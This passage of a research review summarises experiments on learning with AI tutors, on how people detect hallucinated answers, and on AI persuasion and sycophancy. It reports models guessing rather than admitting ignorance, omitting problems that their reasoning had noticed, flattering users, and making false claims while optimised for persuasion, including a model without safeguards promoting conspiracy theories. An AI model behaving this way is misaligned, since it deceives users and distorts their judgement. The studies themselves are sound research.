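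In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the fraction problems alone. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used the AI, and they solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent for people who were never given it. Since they hadn't used the AI, they were probably better at maths or more motivated from the start, although the opening test of three easy problems hadn't shown a clear difference. The people who asked for hints may also have differed in these ways from those who asked for answers.

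Experienced adults can also miss out on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 4.15 points lower, which is about 15 per cent of the total, though the paper gives the gap as 17 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

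The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of working:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
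| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it did best, but there were only two of them. Relying on AI may explain why those who kept asking it to fix their code did badly, but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

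Other trials tested what people retained after using AI. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at an imaginary business and reply to an email from their boss, with or without AI. AI greatly improved the replies. When participants answered questions about the problem immediately afterwards, without AI, the AI group did no worse than the others, and its less educated members did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. These questions tested whether people understood the case they had just worked on, not whether they could solve a new one.

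### AI tutors in real classes

Short experiments can't show what happens when AI becomes part of a course. Researchers have tested this by following ordinary classes for several weeks.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, teachers were to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a later test than pupils in the other classrooms. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That comparison implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, which is partly why the gain in years sounds impressive.

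Google had an interest in a favourable result, but the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced sample, about 81 per cent of those who enrolled. The result could be misleading if the missing pupils differed between the two groups.

Results from a Chinese high school were less clear. Contractor and Reyes describe two experiments there by Dai and colleagues, in which some of 349 students got AI feedback on their regular physics homework for five weeks. In the end-of-term exam, which everyone took without AI, the three groups that had used AI scored 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than the students who hadn't, but these differences could be due to chance. The highest figure is close to the gain in Sierra Leone, so the results from the two countries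 may differ less than they seem to.

### Why the results conflict

Results vary so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to whether AI will help a particular class. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 student trials that compared AI with no AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of language models as personal study aids and reports an average gain of 0.53. Its prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.81 to 1.88.

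Time limits explain some of the variation. Students in a 35-minute session gain little by finishing early, but students at home can use AI to finish their homework sooner and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which most of the loss in exam scores was among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got the same scores as those students. On one learning platform, study time on the kinds of problems AI can solve also fell after ChatGPT's release.

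Time can't be the only factor, because the Turkish practice sessions had a fixed length and students still did worse in the exam. The effect of AI probably also depends on whether it takes over the step that the learner needs to practise. A student who has AI draft an essay about CRISPR has more time to read about CRISPR, but a student who has it add fractions loses practice in adding them. This explanation fits most of the trials, but Fan points out that none of them directly tests it. Researchers can randomly assign software that gives hints or answers, but they can't assign whether the student does the thinking, because one student may read hints passively while another carefully checks a complete answer.

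Results also depend on the comparison group, since AI may look useful beside a textbook but unimpressive beside a good teacher. In Sierra Leone, the classes without AI continued their regular classwork. Contractor and Reyes point to other studies that compared AI with human tutoring, active learning in class or note-taking. Those studies show how AI compares with another good way to learn, not how much people learn from it in total.

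Teachers may also help by making sure pupils use the tutor and by choosing what they use it for. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their lessons, 69 per cent of pupils engaged with it. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues, which divided 759 secondary students into a group that could practise English with AI in teacher-led sessions and a group without AI. The AI group gained 0.24 standard deviations, but the sessions took place after school, so extra hours of English may explain part of the gain. Neither trial compared the same tutor with and without a teacher's involvement.

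The choice of test can also change the result. A five-question quiz taken immediately mostly measures recent memory, while an exam on new problems measures skill. In an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes also include, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program with or without AI. The groups did equally well on an immediate test. A week later, the AI group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher at changing existing code, though this difference was only marginally significant.

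### Study habits that may help

In most of these trials, learners chose how to use AI, so the successful habits may just be the habits of good students. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students some Python or game theory and let about two-thirds of them use GPT until the exam. Students who tried problems first, questioned GPT's answers or corrected its mistakes did better in the exam than students who copied. But students who already knew more were also more likely to do these things, and a student can correct a mistake in game theory only if they know enough to notice it.

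Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that provide better evidence. In each, researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later test scores.

**Asking for hints instead of answers** has the most support. In the Turkish trial, students with the hint-giving tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with ordinary GPT-4. People who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment also did better, although they chose to do so rather than being assigned to. But in a trial by Bassner and colleagues, programming students in Munich whose tutor was designed to guide them learned no more than students with ordinary ChatGPT, and neither group learned more than students without AI.

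**Asking for explanations and following them up** has moderate support. Hou and colleagues gave some engineering students a structured sequence of prompts to use with AI. These students scored 0.78 standard deviations higher than students who used AI without the prompts. The effect is very large and the trial had only 95 students, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect. The Middlebury students and the programmers learning Trio showed a similar pattern, but they weren't randomly assigned to ask for explanations.

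Telling students about good habits may not be enough. Gallegos gave learners written guidance on using AI, and their scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Franco and colleagues did something similar with students learning Esperanto in Nottingham. Those students pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't improve. Software that withholds answers worked better in Turkey than advice did in Nottingham, perhaps because it saves students from having to resist temptation.

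**Taking notes while using AI** has some support from a randomised experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues on reading in secondary schools. Requiring notes raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. The benefit is small, but note-taking adds little work and can be done with any chatbot.

The most relevant randomised evidence doesn't support **trying first and asking AI later**, although Yi and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Fischer and colleagues had students in Berlin read economics texts, some with an AI tutor. Students who could use the tutor throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations more than students with only the texts. For those who had to read alone for ten minutes first, the difference was 0.13, which might be due to chance. Reading alone isn't the same as attempting a problem, so trying first may still help in subjects such as maths.

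**Doing the task oneself and asking AI for feedback** has strong support for one skill, responding to others with empathy. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised this skill while AI assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured. Feedback on algebra or history may not work as well.

**Keeping up the same amount of study time** has only indirect support. Strömberg and colleagues found no loss in exam performance among AI users who spent as long on homework as other students. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users did much better on the unaided questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. In both studies, the people who kept working may have been more diligent anyway.

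**Testing oneself with the AI closed** is supported more by older research on recall than by these trials, which used unaided tests to measure learning, not to improve it. It also helps people check how well they understand something, which they often misjudge. A student who has just read an explanation of how to subtract fractions can close the chatbot and try 5/6 − 1/4. If the student can't get 7/12, the explanation hasn't yet taught them how to do it.

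## Experiments on how people detect wrong answers

Good study habits help people remember what an AI system tells them, whether or not it is true. So people who learn from these systems also need to notice mistakes, which is hard because a hallucination reads much like any other sentence. To find out how often people notice, researchers have given them assistants designed to sometimes answer incorrectly.

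### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that both main stages of training encourage such guesses.

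Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it will lack using Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact is one the sample missed. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Sentences about someone's birthday usually give a date, so the model tends to give one even when it hasn't read the right one.

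This estimate follows from a more general result, which links writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose that V of the plausible statements on a subject are valid and E are errors. Anyone can use a base model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If this method missorts a share m of an even mix of valid statements and errors, then the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

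2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities at that cut-off depart from the real frequencies. Pre-training tends to keep δ small. For a birthday, V/E is small too, because there are 364 wrong dates. If the model can't tell right dates from wrong ones at all, m is close to a half, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The other guesses the remaining 40, with a 10 per cent chance of being right each time. On average, it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't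 know".

They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) The model that guessed would gain 4 points from its guesses and lose 108, ending on −44, while the other would still score 60.

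This shows why guessing can raise benchmark scores, but not how much of any model's guessing results from that incentive. People who rate answers during preference tuning often prefer confident ones, so *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this stage can also reward a model for inventing a plausible answer instead of admitting it doesn't know.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by having it look up answers to a fixed list of questions, do sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true, because a system can avoid false statements by leaving questions unanswered. But most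 people would find such a system much less useful than a chatbot.

### How often current models invent facts

How often models hallucinate depends on what people ask, so no single figure describes it. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 requests for recommendations that contained a hidden problem. For example, someone wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the model's catalogue doesn't list type sizes. The model should point this out rather than recommend a book and make up its type size.

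For the nine models released in 2026, between 1.8 and 13.2 per cent of answers contained facts that weren't in the supplied data, depending on the model. The rate was 3.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 13.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 46 and 54 per cent for two Llama models from 2024. Some of these facts may have been true, since the count includes anything a model brought in from outside the data. The requests were designed to cause problems, so the rate for everyday questions could be quite different. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

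Models overlooked the problem in a request much more often than they invented facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at spotting the problem, mentioned it only 60 per cent of the time. When a request left out a detail that the choice depended on, such as how much weight a gym bench had to hold, the models pointed this out in only 10 per cent of cases on average. They objected to only 0.55 per cent of comparable requests that had no problem, so they could have done better by objecting more often.

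Chen, Wu and Chang could read the written reasoning of seven models. In 26.9 per cent of the cases where the reasoning identified the problem, the final answer didn't mention it. The share was 73 per cent for requests with missing details and about 19 per cent for the rest. Leaving the problem out can be sensible, as when a model suggests a bench without first asking about weight. But someone who sees only the answer can't tell that there was any doubt.

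### Following an assistant that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. The pen costs 50p, but many people first think it costs £1.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

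People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71 per cent of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5 per cent of those on which it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the assistant were 12 percentage points more confident than people working alone, and those who faced more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident. In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but didn't clearly change how well they told good advice from bad.

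Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high an estimate of it, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some of the people who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 46 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Trusting the assistant was also not obviously foolish, since nobody had warned participants that it would be wrong about half the time.

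These puzzles gave people no easy way to admit that they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could give that answer. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. The table shows how often people answered "I don't know".

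| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment that asked about confidence, people without AI were right 28 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100. With AI, they were right 10 per cent of the time and their confidence rose to 75.9. These figures come from the groups with no money at stake.

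When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they had a better than even chance of being right. These stakes made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their share of right answers from 10 to 17 per cent. But they still almost never said "I don't know" when they could use the AI.

The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the experiments show what people do when AI is wrong, not how often AI is wrong. GPT-5.5 and other leading models got many of the same questions right. Even without AI, people often gave a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", so they didn't always recognise their own ignorance either. Having an AI answer available made this much worse, even when people hadn't asked for it.

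*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists, as well as novice physicians, made more wrong diagnoses when given wrong AI advice than when given none.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People follow wrong answers partly because explanations do little to help them spot the errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with each model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

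The experiments measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. If people are 90 per cent confident in a set of answers but only 60 per cent of those answers are right, the calibration error for that set is 30 percentage points. The overall error is the average across all sets, weighted by size. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

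People were less well calibrated than the models and were mostly too confident on multiple-choice questions. Their discrimination scores were only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it to readers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". On multiple-choice questions, people could overrule the model. When they did, their own answers were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model's answers they rejected. Most participants weren't experts and had only their existing knowledge to check answers against, so suspecting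 an error didn't help them much.

These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. Readers might do better with a current model's explanations, or worse if its rarer mistakes are more convincing.

### Misjudging one's own understanding

Even a correct answer can leave people overestimating how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step account of how one works, and then rate themselves again. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. The ratings fell much less for topics such as capital cities and film plots, perhaps because people notice a forgotten name more easily than a missing step in a mechanism.

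In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people at European universities studied a concept and solved a logic puzzle, each using one of four assistants. Those who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. An assistant that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. Another, which presented its explanations as if they came from the student's future self, took more mental effort but brought people's sense of their understanding closest to what they had learned. There were only about 21 people per assistant, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

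Studies that only ask people how well they understand something can mislead. For example, in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how an AI system makes decisions, with or without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's ratings of their understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the charts any better, so we can't tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

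People also misjudge how much time AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. Experience didn't correct the mistake, at least within one session. People who had done two tasks with AI used it for 44.5 per cent of later easy tasks, while those who had first worked alone used it for 27.7 per cent. The people who had started with AI were also more inclined to think it was faster.

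### Aids that researchers have tried

**Payment and feedback** together had a large effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. The experiment can't separate their effects, but payment alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments, so feedback probably mattered. Feedback would have shown people that the assistant made mistakes. In everyday use, people often learn that an answer was wrong only much later, if at all.

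**Expressing uncertainty** also helps, if the wording matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people's confidence in those answers fell. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. People didn't answer more questions correctly, though, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. These results were calculated from existing data, so a trial of a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence might turn out differently.

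**Source links and visible inconsistencies** seem promising for helping people detect wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment and a study in which people thought aloud while using a model. It recommends providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting where an answer contradicts itself, but advises developers to test these features with users first.

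Making people think before they see the AI's explanation has some experimental support. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier study in which measures such as a compulsory wait made people less likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations phrased as questions may work similarly. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which such explanations made people better at spotting flawed reasoning.

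The case for AI literacy training is weaker. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether training would make people more willing to say "I don't know". Written guidance didn't raise exam scores in the Nottingham trial, but that trial measured learning, so training might still help people notice errors.

### Checking an answer step by step

These findings suggest a way of checking answers, although nobody seems to have tested all the steps together. Suppose someone who has moved to a town at 3,000 metres wants to know why pasta takes so long to cook there, and an assistant gives this answer, invented for the example:

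> Air pressure is lower at 3,000 metres, so water boils at about 90°C and pasta cooks more slowly. The strongest flame you can use will bring the boiling water back up to 100°C. A 2017 study in the Journal of Mountain Cookery found that pasta needs 25 per cent more time at this height.

1. **Commit to an answer first.** Before asking, the cook writes down a guess: the water isn't hot enough, and turning up the gas won't help. The advice about the flame now stands out because it contradicts the guess. The experiments on making people think first support this step. Yao also cites a study by Abdel-Karim and colleagues in which physicians thought more critically about a system's output when it conflicted with their own assessment. They thought less critically when it agreed, so this step fails if the cook and the assistant make the same mistake.

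2. **Split the text into claims.** The answer says that air pressure is lower, that water boils at about 90°C, that pasta cooks more slowly, that a strong flame will heat the water to 100°C, and that a study found a 25 per cent difference. Listing these separately makes it harder for the true claims to lend credibility to the others. None of the experiments above tests this step, but it is a reasonable precaution given that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgement. It can miss a mistake in how the claims fit together, so the cook should also check each "so" and "because".

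3. **Open the sources.** The cook searches for the study and can't find it, because neither the study nor the journal exists. The figure of 25 per cent might still be about right, but nothing now supports it. Research on source links gives this step some support. It fails if the cook only checks that a source exists, since a real article may not support the claim, or may itself be wrong.

4. **Look outside the page.** Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it to see what other sources say, which education researchers call lateral reading. A physics textbook would tell the cook that a stronger flame makes water boil away faster but doesn't make it hotter. Lessons in lateral reading have helped students judge websites, but it is less clear how much they help with chatbot answers. This step fails when the other pages all copied the same mistake.

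5. **Ask afresh in a new session.** The cook opens a new conversation and asks how hot boiling water gets on a strong flame at 3,000 metres, without mentioning the first answer. The question shouldn't hint at the expected reply, because models tend to agree with their users. Kalai and colleagues cite automatic methods that detect hallucinations by comparing a model's answers to related questions, and asking twice is a cruder version of the same idea. It works best on random guesses, since two random guesses at a birthday would match only once in 365 tries. It fails on popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time.

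6. **Apply the idea to a new case.** If lower pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, higher pressure should do the opposite. The cook predicts that pasta will cook faster in a sealed pressure cooker, and it does, because the water inside can reach about 120°C. This also casts doubt on the advice about the flame, since mountain cooks would have less need of pressure cookers if a big flame did the same job. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite research in which students who explained ideas to themselves noticed gaps in their knowledge and did better on tests, which supports this step indirectly. It fails if the cook just asks the same assistant whether the prediction is right.

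7. **Spend effort where an error would be costly.** Nobody has time to do all this for every answer. A check is worth making if

   p × q × L > c

   where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose p is 5 per cent and q is 60 per cent. If a mistake about pasta wastes ten minutes, checking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 minutes on average, so even a one-minute search isn't worth it. But suppose the cook wants to preserve green beans in jars. Boiling water doesn't reliably kill the spores that cause botulism, and the pressure setting needed to kill them depends on altitude, so a wrong answer could be fatal. The cook should follow official canning instructions instead of the assistant's. Experiments show that people rely on AI a little more carefully when mistakes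 cost them money. This step fails when people underestimate p, which is easy to do after reading a long, fluent explanation.

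## Experiments on AI persuasion and how people can resist manipulation

People ask AI systems some questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether to support a new tax or apologise to a friend. To decide, they have to weigh arguments. Researchers have measured how much AI systems can change people's views on such questions, and how much it matters whether the arguments are true.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

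*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

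A financial adviser who tells a saver what a fund charges is using rational persuasion. One who falsely says the offer ends tonight is deceiving the saver. One who keeps bringing up the saver's fear of being poor in old age may be manipulating them without saying anything false.

On this account, manipulators act deliberately, but a language model may have no intentions. Pressure can distort the saver's reasoning whether or not anyone intended it, so for people who use AI systems, it makes more sense to define manipulation by how the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues test for it similarly, by counting tactics such as appeals to guilt in a model's replies.

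Training can produce manipulative text even if the model intends nothing and understands nothing about the reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Suppose one reply quotes a real survey and another quotes an invented one with a more striking result. If replies like the second moved people further in the past, the program will send it, because nothing in the process checks whether the survey exists. With open-source models, this method increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

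Preference tuning favors responses that people approve of. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), this partly explains sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate.

### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points. The table shows how much several changes added to this shift.

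| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference to how persuasive AI was in these experiments, though many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Facts mattered much more, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. But instructions to use facts made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time with these instructions and 78 per cent with others.

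False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained about 22 claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. Someone who changes their mind after such a conversation may be reasoning well from what they were told, but six or seven of those claims were false and they had no time to check them.

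*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

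| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI usually replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

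The experiments can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last of these clearly exploits a weakness in people's reasoning. But people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

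### Conspiracy theories

Conversations full of facts can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,044 believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The conversations about the conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's checked claims as true and none as false. The psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most people still believed the theory afterwards.

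In June 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about this study because the researchers had found problems in the public data and in how they had screened participants. They released corrected data in September, and the main result stands. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

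In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also repeated the study and tried to find out why the conversation works. They changed one feature of it at a time and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Like the original | 10.9 |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
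| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about something else. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes another experiment where the conversations reduced belief whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. People seem to have been responding mostly to the arguments, not deferring to a machine.

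AI can also persuade people that conspiracy theories are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a model that argued for or against a theory they were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points when ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. In a similar experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of people who heard the case against the theory and 7 per cent of people who heard the case for it.

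People's impressions of the AI are a poor guide to which kind of conversation they have had. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, but across all four, their overall ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against it.

### Advice that agrees with the user

A model can also change people's judgement by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. A 2025 preprint of this work describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is to blame in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

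The preprint also reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeable model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right. They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

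Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show how much the agreeable model raised people's certainty and how much the other model lowered it. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case becoming more certain wasn't a mistake.

The agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how they might see it, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make peace. People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others. But in ordinary use, people may take the same behaviour as a sign that the model understands them.

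### Tests of manipulative tactics

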